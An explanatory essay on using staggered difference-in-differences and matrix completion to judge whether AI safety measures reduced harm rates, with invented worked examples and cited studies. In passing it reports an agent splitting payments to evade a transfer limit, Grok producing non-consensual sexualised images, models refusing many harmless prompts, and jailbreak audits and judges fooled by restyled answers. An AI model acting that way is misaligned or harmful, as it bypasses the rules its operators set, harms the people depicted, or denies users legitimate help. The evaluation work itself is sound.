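# Staggered difference-in-differences and matrix completion for judging whether a safety measure lowered harm rates

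## The question and a small worked example

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a policy, a drug or a product change by taking the change in an outcome in places that got it and subtracting the change over the same period in places that did not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. Matrix completion is a newer method that statisticians and computer scientists developed to fill gaps in large tables of numbers. Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2017), in *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models*, adapted it to estimate the same kind of effect, including when different units get the policy at different dates, which economists call staggered adoption.

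Adoption is staggered when a company launches a safety measure in one AI chat product after another. The measure might be a harm classifier, which is software that screens prompts and replies and blocks the dangerous ones, or a refusal update, which retrains the model to decline more requests. Suppose the chat app gets the measure in March, the API (the interface through which other firms' software calls the model) gets it in June, and one country's version doesn't get it at all. By autumn the company has a monthly harm rate for each product, measured as the number of harmful outcomes per 10,000 conversations. It wants to know whether the measure lowered the harm rate.

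### Three invented products

The table below gives invented harm rates for three products over four months.

| Product (invented data) | Classifier on from | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 2 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| B | month 4 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| C | never | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

A cohort is all the products that get the measure on the same date. Here A is the only product in the month-2 cohort, B is the only product in the month-4 cohort, and C is never-treated. A real cohort could contain dozens of products.

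Because the data are invented, we can also specify the harm rate each product would have had with the classifier off, which no company ever observes. Suppose that rate rises by 1 a month for every product, perhaps because users share a new trick for getting past refusals. Product A's rate would then have gone from 20 to 21, 22 and 23, and B's would have reached 33 in month 4. These rates are the untreated outcomes. We write $Y_{it}(0)$ for the untreated outcome of product $i$ in month $t$, and $Y_{it}(1)$ for its outcome with the measure on. Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes because only one of the two ever happens.

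The effect of the classifier on a product in a given month is $Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0)$. For A, this is 19 − 21 = −2 in month 2, −5 in month 3, and −8 in month 4. For B, it is 31 − 33 = −2 in month 4. The average of these four effects, −17/4 = −4.25, is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). It is the mean difference between what happened and what would have happened without the classifier, over the product-months in which the classifier was on. The ATT does not cover C, where the classifier might have a larger or smaller effect, so a company deciding whether to extend it to C would need further argument.

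The average also depends on how product-months are weighted. The figure of −4.25 counts every treated product-month equally, however many conversations it holds. If A carried nine times as many conversations as B, the average per conversation would be about −4.9. Baker and colleagues argue that the two averages measure different things, so a large gap between them does not by itself mean that either is wrong. A company that cares about people harmed will usually want the average per conversation.

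### Before and after

Comparing a product's harm rate before and after launch gives the classifier's effect only if the rate would otherwise have stayed constant. Here the untreated rates were rising, so the comparison understates the effect. Product A's rate fell by 1, from 20 to 19, although the classifier had lowered it by 2. Product B's rate averaged 31 over the three months before launch and was 31 in the launch month, so an analyst who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the classifier had done nothing. If the untreated rates had been falling, a classifier with no effect would have appeared to reduce harm.

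Real AI products do shift like this. For *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman tested four chatbots in Canada in May and June 2026. They had a language model spend up to 20 turns trying to talk each chatbot into producing harmful content. Partway through, Google released a new Gemini model, and the researchers repeated the full set of attacks on it through the API. The overall success rate was 58% before the change and 62% after, a difference within noise. But attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 successes in 12 runs to 4 in 12, while attacks seeking material for bullying children rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. If Google had launched a self-harm filter that same week, a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the drop in self-harm successes to the filter. With so few runs, the sizes of these shifts are uncertain, though a move from 1 in 6 to 6 in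 6 is unlikely to be chance alone. An outside analyst may not even know that the model changed, since many updates happen silently, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

Companies still publish before-and-after figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits an update of 3 October 2025 with reducing responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The strength of this evidence depends on where the responses came from. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes the reduction as a fall in production traffic, meaning real users' conversations. If so, the figure combines the update's effect with that of any change in who was using ChatGPT that autumn or what they were writing about.

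OpenAI also compared the model's August version with the updated one on prepared tests. If both versions face the same prompts, changes in usage over time can't affect the comparison. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, though, and warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". A better score on these prompts is good evidence that the model changed, but it doesn't measure how many fewer people came to harm.

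### Covered and uncovered

Comparing products with each other in the same month also removes the effect of calendar time, but it introduces a different error. In month 2, product A has the classifier and a rate of 19 harmful outcomes per 10,000 conversations, while C has no classifier and a rate of 11, so the classifier appears to add 8. Compared with B, which has a rate of 31, the classifier appears to remove 12. Both differences consist mostly of a gap of 10 that existed before any product had the classifier. The comparison would work only if covered and uncovered products had the same average untreated rate, as they would tend to if the company had assigned the classifier at random among many products.

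Steel and colleagues faced this problem. Their attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against ChatGPT's API and in 38% against the ChatGPT app. The gap could come from protective layers that the app can carry and the API lacks, from differences between the models tested, or from both. The app mostly served their free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and occasionally the flagship GPT-5.5, while the API runs used GPT-5.3-chat. The researchers say they cannot separate the two effects.

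The same audit is relevant to what should count as a product. An app and an API that one company builds on the same family of models may need to count as two products, because they can differ in their filters, their users, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation and, as here, the model that answers.

For a tighter comparison, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts within seconds of each other to the API and the chat interface of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher in accuracy on average, and for ChatGPT the gap was comparable to the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The companies do not generally reveal which exact version answers in the app, so Wang and colleagues had to match the models by their public names and do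 not claim to know the cause of the gap. Their tests measured accuracy, bias and flattery, not harm rates.

In a rollout study, two deployments belong in separate rows of the table if they behave differently and the company can switch a measure on in one while leaving it off in the other. Why they behave differently hardly matters. The rows can still be correlated, because a new model behind both deployments will change how both behave at once. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

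### Subtracting twice

Each of the two failed comparisons takes care of what ruins the other. Comparing A with its own past removes the fact that A is a more dangerous product than C. Comparing A with C over the same month removes the general rise. Difference-in-differences does both, and for A in month 2 the whole calculation is

(19 − 20) − (11 − 10) = −1 − 1 = −2,

which is the true effect.

Baker and colleagues work through a real case with the same four-number structure. In 2014 some American states extended Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults, and others did not. In the states that did, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 between 2013 and 2014, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the expansion increased deaths. A comparison across states in 2014 would suggest that it greatly reduced them, because the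 expanding states had 326.5 deaths per 100,000 and the others had 382.7. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 6.3 rise in the other states from the 3.7 rise in the expanding states, which gives an estimated effect of −2.6 deaths per 100,000. The standard error is 1.5, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about −5.5 to just above zero. Baker and colleagues offer the figure as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect.

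To see why the subtraction works when it does, split A's observed 19 into its untreated outcome and the effect, 21 + (−2), and put that into the calculation:

(21 − 2 − 20) − (11 − 10) = −2 + [(21 − 20) − (11 − 10)].

The first term on the right is the effect. The term in square brackets is the change in A's harm rate that would have occurred without the classifier, minus the actual change in C's. If these two changes are equal, the bracket is zero and the estimate equals the effect. The parallel trends assumption is that they are equal, meaning that without the measure, average harm rates in treated and comparison products would have changed by the same amount.

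Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2023) stress in *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* that parallel trends requires the gap between the groups to stay the same without the measure, but does not require the groups to be comparable. C can have half of A's harm rate for reasons nobody understands. A "trend" here is any change between two periods and need not follow a straight line. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) states the condition in terms of bias, which here means that the company may have picked its worst products first, provided the bias from that choice is the same before and after the launch. The untreated outcomes in the invented table meet this condition in the simplest way. Each is a fixed level for the product (20, 30 or 10) plus an amount for the month (0, 1, 2 or 3) that is the same for all products. The standard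 regression for such data, two-way fixed effects, has one term for each product, one for each month and one for having the measure. With two products and two months, it gives the same estimate of −2.

Parallel trends also cannot be checked directly. Suppose users of A had taken to the new trick faster than users of C, and A's rate would have risen by 3 in month 2 without the measure, instead of 1. The true effect would then be 19 − 23 = −4, but the calculation would still give −2 from the same four observed numbers. We could not detect the error from the table, because the rate of 23 was never observed.

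### Filling the blanks

Athey and colleagues set the problem out in a way that makes the missing numbers visible. They write the outcomes as a matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each period, and put a question mark wherever the untreated outcome is missing. For the three products that gives:

| Untreated harm rate (invented data) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
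| A | 20 | ? | ? | ? |
| B | 30 | 31 | 32 | ? |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The table no longer includes the observed values for A (19, 17 and 15) and B (31), because they are outcomes with the classifier on. The company still has them and will need them at the end.

Even the remaining cells depend on assumptions. In *Discussion of "Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random"*, Ben-Michael and Feller (2026) name two assumptions under which a unit's observed outcome is its untreated outcome until its own launch date and its treated outcome from then on.

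The first assumption is no anticipation, which means that the measure has no effect before it launches. Suppose the company announces the classifier a month early and some abusive users leave A at once, so that A's rate in month 1 is 18 instead of 20. The calculation for month 2 becomes (19 − 18) − (11 − 10) = 0. The estimate shows no effect because the month 1 rate already includes part of it. Baker and colleagues' remedy is to count treatment from the announcement if that is when behaviour changed, but this helps only if the analyst knows that behaviour changed then.

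The second is no spillover between products, which Ben-Michael and Feller call no interference. It means that a product's harm rate depends on whether that product has the measure, but not on whether other products do. Users whom the classifier blocks in A might take their requests to C. If that pushed C from 11 to 12 in month 2, the calculation would give (19 − 20) − (12 − 10) = −3 instead of −2, and the measure would look more effective because some of the harm had moved to C. This seems a more serious worry for chat products from one company, which a user can often switch between in seconds, than for counties and health insurance.

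If both assumptions hold, the visible cells are sound and only the four blanks need filling. In difference-in-differences, the analyst takes a product's last untreated rate and adds the change since then in products that the measure has not reached. For A that gives 20 + 1 = 21, then 22 and 23, and for B it gives 32 + 1 = 33. In matrix completion, the analyst looks for a few patterns that the products and months share, and fills the blanks so that the whole table follows them. This allows products to respond to the same event by different amounts, as when a new trick adds 1 to the rate in one product and 3 in another. With either method, the analyst then subtracts the filled-in rates from the observed ones and averages the differences.

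The blanks in a staggered rollout form a staircase, so later months have fewer untreated outcomes. In month 4 the only untreated outcome is C's 13, and every estimate for that month depends on it. If C had recorded 15, because of one bad week or a miscount by reviewers, difference-in-differences would put 25 and 35 in the month-4 blanks for A and B. The estimated ATT would go from −4.25 to −5.25 even though the classifier had not changed.

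## Measuring the harm rate before and after a safety measure

The invented table of three products took each harm rate as known. A real company has to estimate it, since nobody can read millions of conversations. It usually runs a detector over them, which may be a trained classifier or a language model with grading instructions (an LLM judge). The detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. If $h$ is the true share of harmful conversations, the measured share is

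$$m = \text{sensitivity} \times h + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - h).$$

The first term is the harm the detector catches, and the second is its false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used this relation in 1978 to correct disease screening results, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose the true harm rate in one product stays at 20 per 10,000, leaving false alarms aside for now. With a detector sensitivity of 0.9, the measured rate is 18. A refusal update then changes the style of the model's answers, so that harmful ones open with a warning or are written as stories. Sensitivity falls to 0.7 and the measured rate falls to 14, a 22% drop with no change in the true rate. A comparison product without the update doesn't correct this error, because its measured rate stays flat and difference-in-differences gives an effect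 of −4 per 10,000.

Some judges react to style. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting answers as stories while keeping their meaning made some judges more likely to pass unsafe answers as safe. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 replies without changing the replies themselves. Most of their eight judges' verdicts barely changed, but some judges had weaknesses that were easy to exploit. So a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is possible but not typical, and a company would have to test its own detector to find out whether it happens there.

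### What subtraction removes

The formula can be rearranged as $m = J h + (1 - \text{specificity})$, where $J$ = sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both error rates are the same in every product and every month, difference-in-differences cancels the last term and estimates $J$ times the true effect. With a $J$ of 0.7, a real reduction of 10 per 10,000 is estimated as 7. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) derives the same result for household wealth predicted from satellite images, showing that difference-in-differences removes an error in the level of the predictions but not an error in their slope.

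Measurement errors that stay constant over time can still bias the estimate if they differ between products. Suppose product A has the safety measure and product C is the comparison, with sensitivity of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in C. If the true harm rate rises by 10 in both and the measure does nothing, the measured rates rise by 9 and 6, so the measure appears to have added 3. A change in sensitivity that affects every product at once can also bias the estimate. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the measured rate by 4 in a product with a true rate of 20, but by 2 in a product with a true rate of 10.

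Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) report a real case of unequal errors in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They ran eight detectors from published research on the same 1,040 answers from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one type of attack. Based on human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, a difference well within noise. The HarmBench classifier, a common research tool, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, reversing the HarmBench ranking.

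HarmBench's classifier missed 5 of the 22 human-labelled successes against Llama-2 and 16 of the 26 against Llama-3, so its sensitivity was about 0.77 and 0.38 respectively. The moderation tool scored each answer without the request, and most of its false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A company that launched a refusal update and measured harm with such a tool could therefore record an increase. The human labels came from one annotator and may contain errors, but flagging a refusal as harmful is a mistake under almost any definition of harm.

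The choice of detector can also decide whether a safeguard appears to work. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a model that writes by revising a whole passage at once. With one defence, DiffuGuard, the attack success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier fell from 82.0% to 33.3%. But the share of the same complete responses that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled unsafe rose from 80.7% to 84.0%. The defence also made the text far less natural by a standard statistical measure. This may explain the disagreement, because the HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer carries out the request, and garbled text often fails to do so.

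### Rare harm and false alarms

A specificity of 0.999 means one false alarm per thousand harmless conversations, or about 10 per 10,000. With these false alarms included, the measured rate in the example is 28 before the update and 24 after it, while the true rate is 20 throughout. If specificity fell to 0.998, there would be another 10 false alarms, half the number of real harms.

For rarer events, most flags are false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999, a detector would flag 0.9 real cases and 10 false ones per 10,000 messages. If the real cases halved, the measured rate would fall by only 4%, from 10.9 to about 10.45 per 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its detection to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives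 to catch a useful share of cases.

### Attempted, blocked, completed and viewed

Even with a perfect detector, evaluators must decide what to count. The choice matters most for a measure that works by blocking, because blocking raises some possible counts and lowers others.

| Count | What it includes | After a blocking classifier launches |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted harm | Every harmful request or action, stopped or not | May not change |
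| Blocked harm | Attempts that a safeguard stops | Rises from zero |
| Completed harm | Attempts that end in a harmful answer or action | Should fall |
| Viewed harm | Each time a person sees harmful content | Depends on how widely the remaining cases spread |

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured the first and third of these. They gave language models control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around the limit. On tasks that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs when the software blocked forbidden transfers. When the software let them through, it completed a violation in 41% of runs. The two rates come from separate sets of runs, so they don't show that half of all attempts failed. In one example, the model tried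 a single transfer of $2,000 with blocking on and made two transfers of $1,000 with blocking off.

Completed harm is the right thing to count when judging whether people were harmed less. Attempts are also worth recording because they indicate what would happen if the block failed or a user got around it. If a company counted only blocked attempts, its figure would rise on launch day because blocking had begun, and it would learn little about the number of attempts or completed harms.

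If the same classifier both blocks harm and measures it, the measured rate of completed harm drops to zero after launch, however much harm gets past, because the classifier stops every conversation it would have flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automated judge for transaction agents in live use, describes a similar problem. The judge flagged nothing in one set of tests, and the paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

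Social media companies faced a version of this problem earlier. Facebook (2021) reported that its own systems found over 97% of the hate speech it acted on before users reported it, but warned that this "proactive rate" excludes content the company misses. Facebook prefers to measure prevalence, which it calculates by sampling views of content and labelling how many were of content that breaks its rules (Facebook, 2019). YouTube's violative view rate, described in Google's *Transparency Report*, also comes from human review of sampled views. Under both metrics, a post seen by a million people counts a million times as much as a post seen by one. Completed and viewed harm are nearly the same in a private chat, but they differ when a chatbot posts in public.

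### From machine flags to a prevalence of 3%

Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts publicly on the social network X, where users can call it into a thread and ask it to edit a photo. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied how often it produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. They collected about 2 million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, all after X had restricted the feature, and kept the 51,477 in which Grok made an image.

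An open vision-language model, Qwen3.5, screened the 50,041 conversations whose images were still retrievable. It flagged 2,643 (5.3%) as cases in which a user asked for such an image and Grok supplied it. One human annotator reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those screened. The annotator therefore judged about 42% of the flags to be false alarms. Excluding the 57 confirmed conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%.

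This second pass removes false alarms but cannot find cases the first pass missed. Fontana and colleagues checked the model against three annotators on 200 conversations, half of them flagged, and it missed very few. But 100 unflagged conversations are too few to rule out a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, the 47,398 unflagged conversations would include about 470 more cases, enough to raise the prevalence to 4%.

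The 1,436 conversations with missing images are a further gap. Users had probably deleted some of the images, and X's moderators may have removed others. On the extreme assumption that all of them were abusive, the prevalence would have been 5.8%. Missing images could also mislead a before-and-after study. If a safety measure led moderators to delete abusive images faster, researchers would find fewer of them, and the measured rate would fall even if just as many people had already seen the images.

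### Denominators and small counts

A safety measure can also change the harm rate by changing its denominator, the total number of conversations. Suppose a product has 100,000 conversations a month, 200 of them harmful. If a filter drives away a fifth of the harmless conversations and stops none of the harmful ones, the rate rises from 20 to about 25 per 10,000, even though the same number of people are harmed.

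Retries, by contrast, lower the measured harm rate, especially when the company counts only risky requests. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 200 of 1,000 such requests and refuses the other 800. If each refused user then opens a new chat, tries once more and is refused again, the harmful share falls from 20% to 11%, though the number of harmful answers hasn't changed. Refused users behave in different ways. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or stop interacting.

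Publishing the number of harmful outcomes next to the rate exposes both distortions. A rate per user also helps because extra chats don't inflate its denominator, but it is a different quantity. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times its figure for messages.

Even with perfect labels, a sample will contain few harmful conversations when harm is rare. If the true rate is 20 per 10,000, 95% of random samples of 10,000 conversations will contain roughly 11 to 29 harmful ones. If the rate halved, comparing two samples of that size could easily fail to show the drop, and a company would need about 100,000 conversations from each period to be confident of detecting it. At a rate of 1 per 10,000, more than a third of samples of 10,000 would contain no harm, so the analysis couldn't use the logarithm of the rate, which is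 undefined at zero.

These calculations assume that cases occur independently. In the Grok data, however, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of confirmed cases, and the nine most active for 20%. If those nine had stopped for reasons unrelated to any safety measure, the count would have dropped by a fifth. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than calculations from a simple count indicate, even before allowing for shocks that affect a whole product.

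### Keeping the measurement steady

The easiest remedy is to freeze one detector, including its version, instructions and cutoff score, and run it over stored conversations from every product and period. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of 190 exchanges as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2, given the same exchanges and instructions, labelled 4.7%. A company that changed judges in the month it launched a safety measure could mistake that difference for a large drop in harm. Changing the cutoff also changes the measured rate. Using one judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% when they counted only 5.

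Rewording the instructions is also risky. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changes that kept the meaning of the grading rules altered 7.6% of one judge's verdicts, beyond its ordinary variation between identical runs. Yet companies have good reasons to improve their detectors. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. To keep the series comparable, a company can run the old and new detectors side by side for a while, or rescore the old conversations with the new one.

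Freezing the detector does not freeze its sensitivity. In the example at the start of this section the detector never changed, only the answers did. The company therefore also needs people to label a random sample from each period, and from each product, because that is how it learns the current error rates. It can then invert the formula:

$$h = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

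Without false alarms, the corrected estimate is 18/0.9 = 20 before the update and 14/0.7 = 20 after it, so the spurious effect disappears. If the company had labelled only the earlier period, it would have computed 14/0.9 = 15.6 after the update and still reported a fall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) argues for separate labelled samples from the treated and untreated groups, using a second correction that adds the average gap between human labels and the detector's labels to the detector's average. If an analyst pools that gap across the groups, it cancels when they subtract one group from the other. The estimated effect is then biased by the difference in the detector's error between the groups, however many conversations are labelled. Correcting each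 group separately removes this bias. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) warns that this type of correction can also fail when the labelled sample comes from another period or population.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two language models can reverse their ranking. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other on a set of biology questions, but after this shared correction it appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately with the method Mozer discusses restored the right sign but gave a lead of about 15 points. The judge was close to useless on one model's answers, a problem that no formula can fully correct.

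Labelling takes a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. If 20 in 10,000 conversations are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two harmful ones. Reviewers can sample a larger share of the flagged conversations and weight the results back to the whole, as survey statisticians do, provided they also sample unflagged conversations to find the harm that flagging missed. Human labels are also imperfect, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. It helps if reviewers don't know which period or product a conversation came from.

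The company should also count refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals), since a model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero. Yusuf and colleagues gave their test model 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. It refused 55.5% of them with no defence and 64.1% with DiffuGuard, the defence that had seemed so effective when measured with one detector. Another of their defences cut refusals of the safe prompts to 17.9%, but harmful answers to a matching set of unsafe prompts rose from zero to 6.9%.

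## How difference-in-differences uses treated and not-yet-treated products

Once the company has a comparable harm rate for every product and month, it can estimate what the measure did. Until recently the standard way was to fit one regression to the whole table:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \tau D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

In this two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression, $Y_{it}$ is the harm rate of product $i$ in month $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 if the product has the measure that month and 0 if it doesn't. The product effect $\alpha_i$ allows some products to be more dangerous than others, the month effect $\beta_t$ allows for changes common to all of them, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient $\tau$ is the estimated effect of the measure.

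The regression is appealing because it automatically extends the double subtraction to any number of products and launch dates. If the measure has the same effect on every product at all times, $\tau$ is that effect. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) found such regressions in 20% of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012. According to Freedman and colleagues, most researchers seem to have read the coefficient as "some kind of average" of effects that differ. When launches are staggered, the coefficient may not be an average of those effects.

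### A negative weight on the largest effect

On the invented three-product table, TWFE estimates an effect of −2.3 harmful outcomes per 10,000 conversations, while the true ATT is −4.25. The data have no noise and satisfy parallel trends exactly, so the error comes entirely from the regression.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that, under parallel trends, the TWFE coefficient is a weighted sum of the effects in the treated product-months. The weights depend only on who had the measure when, so an analyst can calculate them before seeing a single harm rate. When every product appears in every month, the first step is to compute

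$$\tilde D_{it} = D_{it} - \bar D_i - \bar D_t + \bar D,$$

where $\bar D_i$ is the share of months in which product $i$ has the measure, $\bar D_t$ is the share of products that have it in month $t$, and $\bar D$ is the share of all product-months with the measure on. Dividing each treated product-month's $\tilde D_{it}$ by the sum over all treated product-months gives the weights.

Product A has the classifier in three of its four months, two of the three products have it in month 4, and a third of all product-months have it. For A in month 4, the formula gives 1 − 3/4 − 2/3 + 1/3 = −1/12. The result is negative because the regression in effect predicts a probability of treatment above 1 for that product-month.

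| Treated product-month (invented data) | True effect | $\tilde D_{it}$ | TWFE weight | Weight in the ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, month 2 | −2 | 3/12 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| A, month 3 | −5 | 3/12 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| A, month 4 | −8 | −1/12 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| B, month 4 | −2 | 5/12 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum is 0.3(−2) + 0.3(−5) − 0.1(−8) + 0.5(−2) = −2.3. The classifier's largest reduction, 8 points in A, has a negative weight, so it makes the estimated reduction smaller.

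Without the never-treated product C, the weights become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the estimate shrinks to −0.5. If the classifier had worked even better, and A's rate in month 4 had been 12 instead of 15, the two-product estimate would be +1, and an analyst would conclude that the classifier raised harm.

An analyst with real data doesn't know the true effects, but can calculate how much they would have to vary to make the estimate misleading. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille divide the size of the TWFE estimate by the standard deviation of the weights, after scaling the weights to average 1. This gives the smallest standard deviation of effects across treated product-months at which the true ATT could have the opposite sign to the estimate. For the three-product table it is about 2.6. The true effects in the table have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is close to that threshold, so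 an ordinary amount of variation could be enough to give the estimate the wrong sign.

### The comparison at fault

The weights reveal a problem with the regression but don't explain how it produces its estimate. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) proves that the TWFE estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two cohorts, or between a cohort and the never-treated group, over two stretches of time. In each comparison, one side's treatment status changes and the other's stays the same.

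That rule lets in a bad comparison. Product A's status stays the same between months 3 and 4 because it has the classifier in both, so the regression uses A as a comparison for B, which gets the classifier in month 4:

(31 − 32) − (15 − 17) = −1 + 2 = +1.

The classifier lowered B's rate by 2, but this comparison makes it look as if the classifier raised the rate by 1. A's rate fell by 2 because the common rise added 1 while the classifier's effect on A grew by 3, from −5 to −8. Subtracting A's change from B's correctly removes the common rise, but it also subtracts the growth in the classifier's effect on A, which adds 3 to the estimate for B. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call such comparisons "forbidden".

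TWFE uses A's and B's averages over months 2 and 3 as the baseline, not month 3 alone, which makes the result worse. The full decomposition is:

| Comparison (invented data) | Months used | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with never-treated C | 1–4 | −5 | 0.3 |
| B with never-treated C | 1–4 | −2 | 0.3 |
| A with not-yet-treated B | 1–3 | −3.5 | 0.2 |
| B with already-treated A | 2–4 | +2.5 | 0.2 |

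The first three estimates are correct averages of true effects. The last one raises the total from −2.8 to −2.3. Without C, only the last two comparisons remain, each with a weight of one half, and their average is −0.5.

Goodman-Bacon's weights grow with the size of the groups and are largest for cohorts that launch near the middle of the study. The estimate therefore depends on when the study begins and ends. If the company adds one earlier month of data, in which every product's rate was 1 lower than in month 1, the weight on A's month-4 effect rises from −0.1 to exactly zero and the estimate moves to −2.9, although the classifier has not changed.

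Borusyak and colleagues give the general condition for a complete table. No weight is negative if the never-treated products contribute at least as many product-months before the first launch as the later adopters contribute untreated product-months after it. The original table fails this condition because it has only one never-treated product-month before the launch (C in month 1) and two untreated product-months from a later adopter after it (B in months 2 and 3). Even if the table met the condition, the largest effect could still get a weight of zero, far below the quarter it would get under equal weighting.

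De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's later survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), points out that the fault disappears if each product's effect stays constant over time, even if it differs between products. It also finds constant effects implausible in many applications. They seem especially unlikely for a safety measure, whose effect can grow as abusive users leave, or fade as users share ways around the filter. TWFE tends to understate an effect that grows. If A's effect had instead faded from −8 in month 3 to −5 in month 4, comparing B with A would have given −5 for a true effect of −2.

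Both errors occur in real data. Goodman-Bacon re-analysed a study of American divorce reforms, whose effect on women's suicide rates grew over the years. TWFE gave about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5. Borusyak and colleagues studied the 2008 tax rebates, where households spent most of the extra money quickly. The estimate of extra spending over three months was about $60 when the regression grouped the weeks after payment into months, and about $27 when it had a separate coefficient for every week.

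In simulated data from Freedman and colleagues, a drug lowers mortality in every state that receives it, but TWFE estimates an increase of 5.1 deaths per 100,000. Such reversals are not the norm. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) found that replacing TWFE with newer estimators changed the sign in 12–15% of comparisons drawn from published economics papers, and some of those changes came from noise alone.

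### Event studies can fail too

An event-study regression replaces the single treatment indicator with one for each month before and after launch, which lets the effect grow or fade. It still assumes that the effect follows the same path in every cohort. Sun and Abraham showed that when these paths differ, the coefficient for one month can include effects from other months, and the differences alone can create an apparent trend before launch (summarised in Sant'Anna 2024, *Difference-in-Differences methods*).

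One change to the invented table shows this. Suppose the classifier lowers B's rate by 6 instead of 2 in its launch month, so B's rate in month 4 is 27. Parallel trends still hold exactly, but the event-study regression, with the month before launch as the baseline, gives coefficients of +1.5 for three months before launch and +0.5 for two months before. An analyst would think that harm was already falling before the classifier launched. The coefficient for one month after launch is −6.5, although only A has been observed that long and its effect was −5.

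The regression has to use the same launch-month effect for A and B. Its estimate of −4 lies between −2 and −6 and fits neither product. To reduce the misfit, the regression shifts its product and month effects, and the coefficients for other months change to compensate.

### One effect at a time

The corrected methods all compare a newly treated product only with products that do not yet have the measure, a principle Freedman and colleagues call "clean controls." They differ in how they build the comparison and combine the results.

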